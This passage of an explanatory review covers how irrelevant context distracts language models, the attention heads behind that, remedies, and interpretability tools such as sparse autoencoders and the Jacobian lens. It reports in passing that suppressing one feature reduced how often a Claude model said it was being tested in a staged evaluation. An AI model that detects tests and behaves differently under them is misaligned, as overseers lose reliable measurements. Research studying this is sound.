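| Essays between evidence and question | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Spaces before both | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Masked tokens between evidence and question | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |

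Spaces did less harm than essays on every task, so the content of the padding matters. But most of the loss on multiple-choice questions remained when the padding was blank, and even when the evidence was right next to the question. Failure to find the evidence is a poor explanation for that loss, because in a separate run with 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama could still copy the evidence and question word for word for 97% of these problems, the same share as without padding.

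The masked condition is harder to interpret because masking did considerably more harm than spaces on school arithmetic and programming. It should have done less if its only effect were to remove the remaining distraction. Training may not have prepared the model for a large gap between two pieces of readable text. Du and colleagues connect their results with earlier work that attributes such effects to the positions a model encounters most often in training.

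The spaces lowered the scores of larger commercial models less. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task and nothing on addition, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 to 9 points on school arithmetic. Claude lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but its results are identical for two unrelated tasks, which suggests a mistake in the table. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The small change in GPT-5.5's average accuracy after 10,000 meaningless tokens fits the same pattern, although those prompts kept each question in one piece. Du and colleagues report only average accuracy, so gains on some questions could hide losses on others.

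### Does more reasoning help?

The main results for random letters come from models that did little or no thinking before they answered. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.4 think at its lowest setting on MMLU-Pro, instability and worst-tail degradation fell sharply, almost to the level of GPT-5.5. Further thinking helped less, and going from medium to high effort did not reduce worst-tail degradation in either model. At high effort, GPT-5.4's calculation errors largely disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

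GPT-4.1 has no thinking mode, so the researchers instructed it to reason step by step in its answer. The table shows its worst-tail degradation in percentage points:

| Test | Brief explanation | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 22.7 | 3.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.7 | 6.4 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.4 | 4.8 |

The reduction was much smaller for obscure facts than for GPQA and MMLU-Pro. A model can correct a calculation by working through it, but there may be no steps that lead to the name of a football team. Part of the reduction may come from higher accuracy in general. Without any irrelevant text, low-effort thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 81.2% to 87.9%, so there were probably fewer questions on which the model was uncertain and easily swayed.

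Other experiments found that longer reasoning can make distraction worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for tasks on which models, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1, become less accurate as they reason for longer. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests but fell on other tasks that the researchers constructed. On some of these tasks, Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant information the longer they reasoned.

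*Lost in the Noise* (2026) later used the same approach to test the effect of distractors. The paper sorted five model answers to each question by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. Without distractors, answers with longer reasoning were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others. The test then added "hard negatives", a term from search research for text that resembles useful evidence but does not help. With these added, answers with longer reasoning were less accurate on all four benchmarks and for every model.

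This comparison does not prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model that is already confused may write more as a result. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the amount of effort themselves, but their irrelevant text offered less to reason about than a plausible hard negative does. The improvement they found also came mostly from the step between no thinking and a little, whereas *Lost in the Noise* compared shorter and longer answers from models that were already reasoning. Some reasoning could therefore protect a model from meaningless text, while more reasoning could make it more likely to use a plausible distractor. Varying both the effort setting and the kind of distractor on the same questions could test this.

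## What happens inside a distracted model, and what reduces the effect?

Irrelevant text can lead to a wrong answer by raising the score of a wrong word or lowering the score of the right one. Experiments on small open models have found both effects and linked each to a small share of the attention heads.

### Words in the prompt gain score

*Llama See, Llama Do* measured contextual entrainment, the boost that tokens get from appearing earlier in the prompt. Its experiments put four kinds of text before a factual query such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", which should continue with "orange". A related context states the same kind of fact about something else, for example that bananas are white on the inside. A counterfactual context has the same form but is false, for example that bananas are green on the inside. An irrelevant context states a different kind of fact,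 and a random context is a single word.

The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B. The context word is the object of the added fact, such as "white" or "Ottawa", or the random word itself.

| Context | Example | Change in the context word's logit | Change in the right answer's logit | Right answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | +4.08 | +0.75 | 39% → 47% |
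| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | +4.92 | −1.23 | 38% → 35% |
| Random | Promotion | +4.01 | −1.17 | 38% → 34% |

Even a random word gained about four points, but most context words start from such a low score that they remain unlikely answers. An irrelevant fact raised the average probability of the context word from 0.008% to 0.25%. Entrainment does more harm when the word was already a plausible answer. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly completes "Greece is located on the continent of", but adding the single word "Asia" before the query distracts it.

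Earlier research found a more specific kind of copying, called induction. If a prompt contains the sequence A B and later A again, certain attention heads raise the score of B. Entrainment does not need the second A, since the score of "Promotion" rises even though the question repeats none of the text around that word.

False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" in a question about Greece more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". The false sentence gives no evidence about Greece, so it still distracts the model rather than contradicting the fact in question. The experiment does not show why false statements have a stronger effect.

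Related facts usually helped, as in the earlier example about the language of Argentina. For questions about a country's language, even irrelevant facts raised the right answer's average probability from 23% to 56%, while random words lowered it from 22% to 18%. Perhaps any factual sentence is enough to show that "language" is meant literally. In the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, irrelevant facts raised the right answer's average probability across all relations from 27% to 34%.

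Entrainment also affects whole sentences. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied 26 open models from seven families. One of their prompts states that Paris is part of France and then asks which country Tokyo is in. They measured entrainment by how much adding a sentence to the prompt raised the average log probability of that sentence's tokens as a reply. They reported that as models get larger, this effect shrinks, but the context has more influence on replies that do not repeat it. Larger models may therefore copy less but still be distracted in other ways.

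### Searching for entrainment heads

To find the heads behind entrainment, *Llama See, Llama Do* gave each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B a switch. Setting a switch to off replaces the head's output with zero. A learned number determines how likely each switch is to be off, and the training program adjusts these numbers to minimise

loss = logit of the context word − logit of the right answer + λ × penalty for heads switched off

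The constant λ controls how strongly the search favors a small set of heads. The search changes only the switches, not the model's own parameters. It covers all heads together because testing them one at a time can miss heads that work jointly or replace each other.

The search selected between 30 and 110 heads for each of the 15 relations in the study, or about 3–11% of all heads. For questions about capitals, it selected 36. In one prompt, the false statement that the capital of Germany is Moscow comes before a question about the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the possible next tokens. With the 36 heads turned off, they fell to 53rd and 68th.

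Across all the test questions about capitals, the right answer led the context word by 10.76 logits without context and by 7.69 with it. Switching off the heads increased the lead to 13.20, which is more than the lead without context because the search maximizes the lead rather than restoring it to its original value. The test shows that these heads promote words from the context, but it doesn't show that switching them off corrects wrong answers, because the right answer ranked first on average in every condition.

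### Is there a separate set for each relation?

*Llama See, Llama Do* concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation or task, because each search returned a different set. But repeated searches on the same relation also returned different sets. Five further runs on capitals selected between 60 and 96 heads each. For any two runs, 32–55% of the heads selected by at least one were selected by both. Random selection would have given 3–5%, so chance does not explain the overlap, but a difference between the sets for two relations does not prove that the relations use different heads.

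Switching off the heads found for capitals also helped with other relations. On questions about a country's largest city, it increased the right answer's lead from 8.68 to 13.27, almost as much as switching off the heads found for that relation (13.35). On questions about company headquarters, it increased the lead from 3.94 to only 6.81, while switching off that relation's own heads increased it to 14.68.

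Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, examined this overlap with 19 relations in four families: associations (such as capitals), attributes, parts and wholes, and categories. They put a true but distracting sentence before each prompt, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They kept only the cases in which the model preferred the right answer without the distracting sentence, and in which adding it reduced that answer's lead by at least 0.5 logits. This left 1,722 of the 2,280 test cases for Llama-3.1-8B.

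They scored each set of heads by

recovery = increase in the lead from switching off the heads ÷ loss of lead caused by the added sentence

If the sentence reduces the lead by 2 logits and switching off the heads increases it by 3, the recovery is 1.5. Every set contained 80 heads. The last column of the table shows how often the right answer was among the model's top three tokens in a separate test without distracting text.

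| Heads switched off | Recovery | Right answer in the top three without distraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.9% |
| Found by a search over all relations | 1.464 | 84.1% |
| Found by a search within the relation's family | 1.306 | 82.2% |
| Found by a search on the relation itself | 1.404 | 78.5% |
| Family heads, excluding those from the search over all relations | 0.959 | – |
| Heads that the single-relation searches rarely selected | 0.082 | – |

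The 80 heads found by searching over all relations worked slightly better on average than heads found for the relation being tested. Seventy-five of the 80 also appeared in at least one single-relation set. On average, a single-relation set contained 33 of them, compared with about six expected by chance.

The size of the effect still depended on the relation used to find the heads. Heads found on the same relation increased the lead by 4.72 logits on average, heads from another relation in the same family by 3.16, and heads from a different family by 2.80. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds a shared core and smaller parts that depend on the family and relation. They found similar patterns in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chu also report a shared set, defined as the heads selected for at least eight of 16 relations, which contains 2–4% of a model's heads.

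This evidence favours a common core of heads over a separate set for each relation. But recoveries above 1 show that switching off the heads often does more than undo the effect of the added sentence. In a gentler test on 100 cases, Zheng and Shi gave the shared heads the outputs they would have produced without the added sentence, which restored 60% of the lost lead. The heads therefore account for much of the effect, and other components may account for part of the rest.

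### How "Computers are useful" affects "Berlin"

Entrainment explains why words from the prompt gain score, but not why the right answer's own logit falls. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, investigated this fall. Their running example is "The capital of Germany is", with one of six texts in front of it. They do not name the model that produced these figures:

| Text before the query | Change in the logit of "Berlin" | Odds of "Berlin" multiplied by |
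|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 | 122 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 | 6.0 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 | 0.10 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 | 0.07 |

The last column is e raised to the power of the logit change, which is the factor by which an answer's odds change if all other scores stay the same. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. If "Berlin" starts at 90%, its odds are 9 to 1. "Computers are useful" would reduce them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, and the longer sentence about computers would reduce them to 0.9 to 1, or 47%. The longer sentence lowers the odds almost as much as the false claim about Munich does.

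The assumption matters because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Kukreja and colleagues also measured the right answer's lead over its strongest rival, using a larger set of factual queries. The short text was an unrelated fact, and the long one was a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens. The table shows the average changes:

| Model | Short text: logit | Short text: lead | Long text: logit | Long text: lead |
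|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

In Llama, the short text lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45, but it also lowered the strongest rival's logit by most of that amount. The right answer's odds relative to that rival fell only to about 76% of their former value, while the drop in its own logit would suggest 23%. In Qwen, the short text even helped the right answer. Long paragraphs reduced the right answer's lead in all five models, but the change in its logit is often a poor measure of how much the lead shrank.

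The position of the irrelevant text mattered little. The loss was similar when Kukreja and colleagues put the text after the query or between the subject and the relation. The loss also stopped growing once the text reached about 50 tokens, though the tests with random letters showed that longer texts can still do harm in other ways.

### What survives and what weakens

The model still gathers information about Germany when the irrelevant sentence is added, so a failure to gather it does not explain the distraction. As described earlier, factual recall usually starts with MLP layers adding associated information at the subject's last token. Kukreja and colleagues measured how much more strongly these layers' outputs favoured words associated with the subject than words associated with a different subject. An irrelevant sentence left this difference practically unchanged.

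At irrelevant words such as "Computers", the MLP outputs also favour associated words. Certain attention heads then carry information about such words to the last position of the prompt. Kukreja and colleagues showed this by replacing the information that the heads read at one word with information about another, while keeping the attention weights fixed. The heads' outputs shifted towards the new word.

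This copying cannot explain most of the lost support for "Berlin". When Kukreja and colleagues stopped eight copying heads from attending to the irrelevant text, the right answer's logit changed by at most about 0.1 in any model. The heads that look for evidence also responded little to unrelated text. In the middle layers, they gave it only about 1% of their attention, compared with 19–27% for a stated answer.

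Kukreja and colleagues therefore searched for heads that attend to the irrelevant text and also give the right answer less support than before. They call these intrusion heads and score each head by

s = average of [a × max(0, D without the text − D with the text)]

Here a is the share of the head's attention from the last position that goes to the irrelevant text, and D is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit. If a head gives the text 30% of its attention and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 2.0 to 1.5, its score on that prompt is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A head scores zero if it gives the text no attention or if its contribution to "Berlin" rises.

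An intrusion head's output is the sum of what it reads from the irrelevant text and what it reads elsewhere. The part from the irrelevant text mostly promotes related words and does little to suppress "Berlin". The loss is in the other part, because the head now gets less support for "Berlin" from the query. In Llama and Mistral, nearly all the attention that moved to the irrelevant text came from a marker at the start of the prompt. This counts against the simple explanation that attention to "Computers" leaves less for "Germany" because attention weights add up to one. In these two models and Qwen, the largest loss of support came from what the heads read at the last position.

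These heads matter much more in some models than in others. Kukreja and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads with the outputs those heads produce when the short irrelevant text is absent. This reversed 93% of the drop in the right answer's logit in GPT-2 XL, 58% in Pythia, 24% in Llama and 18% in Mistral. In Llama and Mistral, most of the drop must therefore come from other components.

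None of Llama's 20 strongest intrusion heads is among the 36 entrainment heads that *Llama See, Llama Do* found for capitals. Two random sets of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence on its own. But 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads.

### Masking ten heads

Intrusion heads also support the right answer, so switching them off completely would remove that support. Kukreja and colleagues instead mask the context so that these heads can't attend to it from the last position. The remaining attention weights are then scaled up to sum to one again. If a head gave the context 20% of its attention, masking multiplies each remaining weight by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

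They chose about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, using factual queries and leaving out heads that also retrieve useful evidence. When they repeated the selection on other tasks, at least nine of the ten heads were the same each time. They then tested the original selection on four tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B, although not every model has results for every condition. The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text each method recovered:

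| Task | Irrelevant text | Mask ten heads | Mask 20 heads, including some that retrieve evidence | Insert the state from a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (arithmetic) | Extra quantities | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC (arithmetic) | One extra sentence | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA (questions about Wikipedia) | Extra paragraphs | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (medical questions) | Extra abstracts | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
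| Average | | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

On HotpotQA, eight extra paragraphs reduced Llama's accuracy from 68% to 18%, and masking ten heads raised it to 47%. Masking 20 heads worked less well on average, which suggests that the larger set includes heads the models need.

The results behind the average recovery of 57% are uneven. With four extra paragraphs, the mask left Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA unchanged at 44%. Pythia's accuracy on PubMedQA rose from 62% to 66% with one irrelevant abstract, then fell to 57% with the mask. A more detailed table in the same paper gives an average recovery of 45.3% on PubMedQA, not 63.3%, which would lower the average over the four tasks to 52%.

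It is also unclear why the mask works. In Llama, a short irrelevant text lowered the right answer's logit on factual queries by 1.45, and masking the ten heads raised it by only 0.009. With a long text, the logit fell by 1.88 and masking raised it by 0.015. The search that found these heads looked for lost support on this same kind of query, yet masking them restores almost none of that support. On the other tasks, the mask may help mainly by reducing support for wrong answers.

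The figure of 97.6% comes from activation patching. For every token of the answer, the program replaces the residual stream at the last position in a late layer with the one from a run without the irrelevant text. In Llama, this happens at layer 30 of 32, when the model has nearly finished computing its prediction, so it is unsurprising that it then answers much as it would have without the irrelevant text. The experiment shows that the harm is reversible at that point, but it is not a usable remedy, because it requires a run without the irrelevant text, and that run already provides an answer.

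Kukreja and colleagues tried this insertion on models with up to 72 billion parameters but tested the mask only on those with about 7 or 8 billion. All these models have openly available weights, and most of the results come from versions that were not trained as assistants. The studies of entrainment heads also used small open models. It is unknown whether the same heads or mechanisms exist in the large commercial models of 2026.

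### What the remedies cost

Most users cannot change a model's attention heads, but they can change the prompt. The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant information. Shi and colleagues found that this instruction improved Codex's accuracy on arithmetic problems with distracting sentences added. The instruction removes nothing from the prompt, so all the evidence remains available. But the model still has to distinguish relevant from irrelevant information, and distraction impairs that ability. In the problem about soap, a model told to ignore irrelevant details might also ignore the fact that each bar lasts two months.

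Filtering removes irrelevant passages before the model reads them. A perfect filter would make any repair inside the model unnecessary. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran et al., 2023) describes a filter that uses a second model to judge whether an answer follows from a passage, and discards the passage if it does not. This filter protected the main model from irrelevant passages but discarded some useful ones. Filtering whole passages also cannot remove a distracting sentence from a passage that contains the answer.

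Because of this cost, Yoran and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. The models became more robust to irrelevant passages and still did well with relevant ones. Yang and colleagues (2025), who built the GSM-DC test, found that training with strong distractors also improved results on problems that differed from those in training. Of the reported methods, this kind of training best balances resisting irrelevant text with using relevant evidence, but it requires access to the model's parameters and suitable examples. A model that learns to ignore misleading passages or extra quantities may still be disturbed by random letters or old conversations.

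Switching off or masking heads requires finding the right heads but not training the model itself. How much this harms performance on other tasks depends on which heads are chosen. *Llama See, Llama Do* reports that switching off the 36 entrainment heads for capitals lowered Llama's accuracy on simple arithmetic, spelling and translation tasks by at most three percentage points, counting an answer as correct if it was among the top three tokens. The spelling and translation tasks required the model to learn from examples in the prompt, so it could still use helpful context.

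In Zheng and Shi's study, switching off the heads found for capitals damaged ordinary recall more than switching off the shared heads. The share of questions about stars and constellations with the right answer in the top three fell from 85.6% to 41.7% with the capitals heads off, but was 87.8% with the shared heads off. Switching off the shared heads did affect the model's use of context in a set of harder tasks, such as matching items to made-up labels shown in the prompt. The right answer was the model's first choice just as often as before, but the share of cases in which it was among the top ten fell from 66.9% to 61.0%.

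Masking intrusion heads has little effect when the context states the answer. When Kukreja and colleagues masked 20 of these heads, the right answer's probability fell by 1–2% in relative terms, depending on the model. Masking the heads that retrieve evidence lowered it by 7–17%.

Masking the whole context in the 20 intrusion heads made the right answer less probable in Llama, Mistral and Qwen when the context mixed useful and irrelevant text, as search results usually do. Masking only the irrelevant part avoids blocking the useful evidence, but it requires identifying that part first, and anyone who can do that could delete it from the prompt instead. Kukreja and colleagues did not compare their mask with trained remedies, so there is no direct evidence on which protects best for the same loss of useful context.

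## Why are a model's internal representations hard to read?

The searches for entrainment and intrusion heads show which components affect an answer, but not what the vectors passing between those components represent. Having every parameter does not reveal this, because the numbers have no labels such as "Germany" or "capital of". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a network's parameters as a single vector with no obvious division into parts. Layers, attention heads and neurons are convenient units because they are part of the network's design, but a unit often contributes to several computations, and many computations are spread across units.

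### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues describe a neuron in a small transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, requests to web servers and Korean text. We therefore cannot tell from this neuron's activation alone which of the four the input contains.

A likely reason for such neurons is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, and researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space. A layer with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but text has far more properties that help predict the next word. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions partly overlap.

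Suppose a model has to record three topics with only two numbers. It can space the directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

- Germany: (1, 0)
- football: (−0.5, 0.87)
- cooking: (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which is −0.5 for each pair. The activation for a text is the sum of the directions of its topics. To read a topic back, the model takes the dot product of the activation with that topic's direction and sets negative results to zero.

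| Topics in the text | Activation | Germany | Football | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Germany and football | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one topic is present, the overlap does no harm, because it produces only negative numbers, which become zero. When two are present, both readings fall to half their proper value, and when three are present, all the readings fall to zero.

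The alternative is to give two topics directions at right angles and drop the third. We can compare the two arrangements by their expected squared error, assuming that each topic occurs independently with probability p. Dropping a topic costs an error of 1 whenever that topic occurs, so the expected error is p. With overlapping directions, the error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 when two topics occur together and 3 when all three do:

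expected error = 0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p²(1 + p)

| How often each topic occurs | Error if one topic is dropped | Error with overlapping directions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of texts | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 10% of texts | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 1% of texts | 0.01 | 0.00015 |

Overlap is slightly worse for topics that occur in half of all texts, but about 66 times better for topics that occur in 1%. Rare topics seldom occur together, and overlap only causes errors when they do. Most facts are relevant to very few texts, so they are good candidates for overlapping storage.

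In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a list of features and recover it. When the features were often active, the networks kept only the most important ones. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, in regular arrangements such as triangles and pentagons. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

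The example also produces neurons with several meanings. If the two numbers in the activation are the values of two neurons, the first neuron is 1 for Germany and −0.5 for football or cooking, so it responds to all three topics. This explanation accounts for neurons like the one Bricken and colleagues describe, but nobody has a list of a real model's features to check it against.

### Sparse autoencoders

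If each text activates only a few features, every activation should be close to a sum of a few directions from a long list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such a list. It takes an activation x from the language model and computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector f has one entry for each direction in the list and is usually much longer than x. The columns of the matrix D are the directions, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

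loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The squared term penalises reconstruction error, and the other term penalises using many directions. The columns of D have a fixed length because otherwise training could avoid the second penalty by making the entries of f tiny and the columns very long.

These two aims conflict. Suppose an activation contains a strong feature with a value of 1 and a faint one with a value of 0.1, at right angles to each other, and λ is 0.2. A perfect reconstruction has no error but a penalty of 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22. If the autoencoder instead assigns 0.9 to the strong feature and zero to the faint one, the error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the penalty is 0.18, for a lower total of 0.20. The best solution understates one feature and omits the other. A smaller λ would preserve both, but more directions would be active at once, and each would be less likely to match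 a single property. Some newer designs fix the number of active directions instead of penalising their size. This avoids the understatement, but researchers still have to choose how many directions to allow.

SAE reconstructions can lose a lot of information. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million directions. The model then predicted text only about as well as it had after 10% of its training computation.

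### Recognising a name

Researchers have used SAEs to find features connected with stored facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small Gemma 2 models about films, cities, songs and sports players. They counted a name as known if the model gave correct facts about it, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong. Across all four kinds of entity, some SAE directions were active mainly at the end of known names and others mainly at the end of unknown names.

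The researchers then strengthened these directions while the chat version of the model answered questions. Strengthening an "unknown" direction made the model decline questions about entities it knew, while strengthening a "known" direction made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The directions therefore influence whether the model tries to answer, and they carry information about the model's own knowledge, separate from the facts. But we cannot tell from an active "known" direction for a city what the model knows about it, or whether it can answer a particular question.

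Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they report that features for declining to answer are active by default and that features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the invented Michael Batkin.

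### From Dallas to Austin

The same paper uses a method called circuit tracing to study how features affect each other within one prompt. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP layer's output using a few active features. It then calculates how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. It keeps the attention weights fixed from the original run, so it does not explain why a head attends to one word rather than another.

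In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the name of a capital city. These others and the Texas features together activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, though more weakly, so the model uses a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

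To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the two-step route, because the original prompt never mentions California and the model still had to supply its capital.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small part of the mechanism. They based this estimate on their own judgement, not a fixed standard. In the Dallas example, the method shows that "Texas" leads to "Austin", but not how the parameters came to contain that connection.

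### Reading the words a model is ready to say

Researchers have to train an SAE and then work out what each direction means. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which produces a list of words directly. It improves on multiplying the residual stream by the model's final matrix, an older technique that is unreliable in early layers because later layers change how the model represents information.

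The Jacobian lens estimates what the remaining layers would do. A program makes the equivalent of a tiny change to each number in the residual stream at a given layer, and measures how much each number in the last layer changes in response, at the same position and at later ones. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian. The program averages the matrix over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (∂h_last ÷ ∂h)

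word scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, h_last is the residual stream at the last layer, W is the model's final matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its prediction. A direction may promote a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. Averaging over many texts removes most of these effects and leaves the words that the direction generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

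For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

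The method gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space component" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions (usually up to 25) can account for. This component never explained more than 10% of the variation in activations, so the method leaves most of what a model computes unread. It can also only detect concepts that fit in one token, so "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". Its readings in the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

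The small readable part has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. For 90 questions with a hidden step, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of that step into its J-space component and the much larger remainder. Swapping only the J-space component produced the expected new answer in 61% of cases. Swapping only the remainder produced it in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers also kept the J-space component from changing in response.

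The lens can also correct the label of an SAE feature, because the texts that activate a feature most are not always enough to identify it. The lens showed that one feature in a Claude model promoted words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", although the texts that activated it most, about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and the expansion of the universe, suggested the label "technical writing". Suppressing this feature during a staged test reduced the number of responses in which the model said it was being tested from 28 out of 50 to 10.

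### Do facts and grammar survive without the J-space?

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the J-space, the part of a model's activations that it can put into words, is not involved in recalling simple facts or using correct grammar. If so, a model could use much of its stored knowledge without the J-space. The detailed results support the claim about grammar, but only partly support the claim about facts.

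To suppress the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions from the residual stream at every token position, in a range of layers. They spared any word that was among the ten most probable next tokens in a normal run, so that they would not simply delete the answer. The table shows some of the results for Sonnet 4.5 when they did this over the widest range of layers:

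| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is acceptable | Almost unchanged |
| SQuAD | Find an answer in a passage | Almost unchanged |
| MMLU | Choose among listed answers | Almost unchanged |
| TriviaQA | Answer a quiz question from memory | Well below normal Haiku 4.5 |
| Two-step questions | Combine two facts | Close to zero |

Other experiments support the claim about grammar. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

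In another case, the next word of a passage had to be an adjective. The model supplied one ("unacceptable"), but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens readings. When asked for the part of speech of the next word, it output "adjective", and related words did appear in the readings. So a model can apply a grammatical category without the J-space, but seems to use the J-space to name it. Most of the SAE features outside the J-space also concern syntax and text layout, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. None of these experiments tested the difficult constructions in BLiMP, so they do not show that every part of a model's grammar would work without the J-space.

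For facts, the result depends on the test. MMLU lists the possible answers, so a model can choose the right one if it has some association between that answer and the question. TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that models could pick out facts in multiple-choice questions that they otherwise failed to recall. TriviaQA questions also often describe their subject indirectly, so part of the drop could come from difficulty working out who or what the question is about.

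That explanation is incomplete, because the J-space also affects answers to direct questions about a named subject. Gurnee and colleagues used prompts such as "The capital of France is" and swapped the direction for "France" with that of another country. In 42 of 48 trials with countries, the model's first choice became the answer for the new country. For example, swapping in China changed the model's answer for the capital to Beijing and for the continent to Asia. Swaps for months and animals worked less often, and swaps for number words never worked at normal strength. A successful swap shows that the model uses this information in the J-space, but other parts of the activation might be enough to produce the answer without it.

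The claim in Anthropic's summary is therefore too broad. Without the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 can still recognise many correct answers, but it has much more trouble producing facts from memory. Neither result shows where the facts are stored, because suppressing the J-space doesn't change the model's parameters.

### Taking the parameters apart

SAEs and the Jacobian lens describe the vectors that pass through a network. Bushnaq and colleagues try to explain the parameters that transform them. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

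W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, like the change that ROME makes when it edits a fact. For an input x it outputs (v · x)u, which is the vector u scaled by how strongly the pattern v is present in x. A weight matrix can be split into more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which lets the method separate features in superposition.

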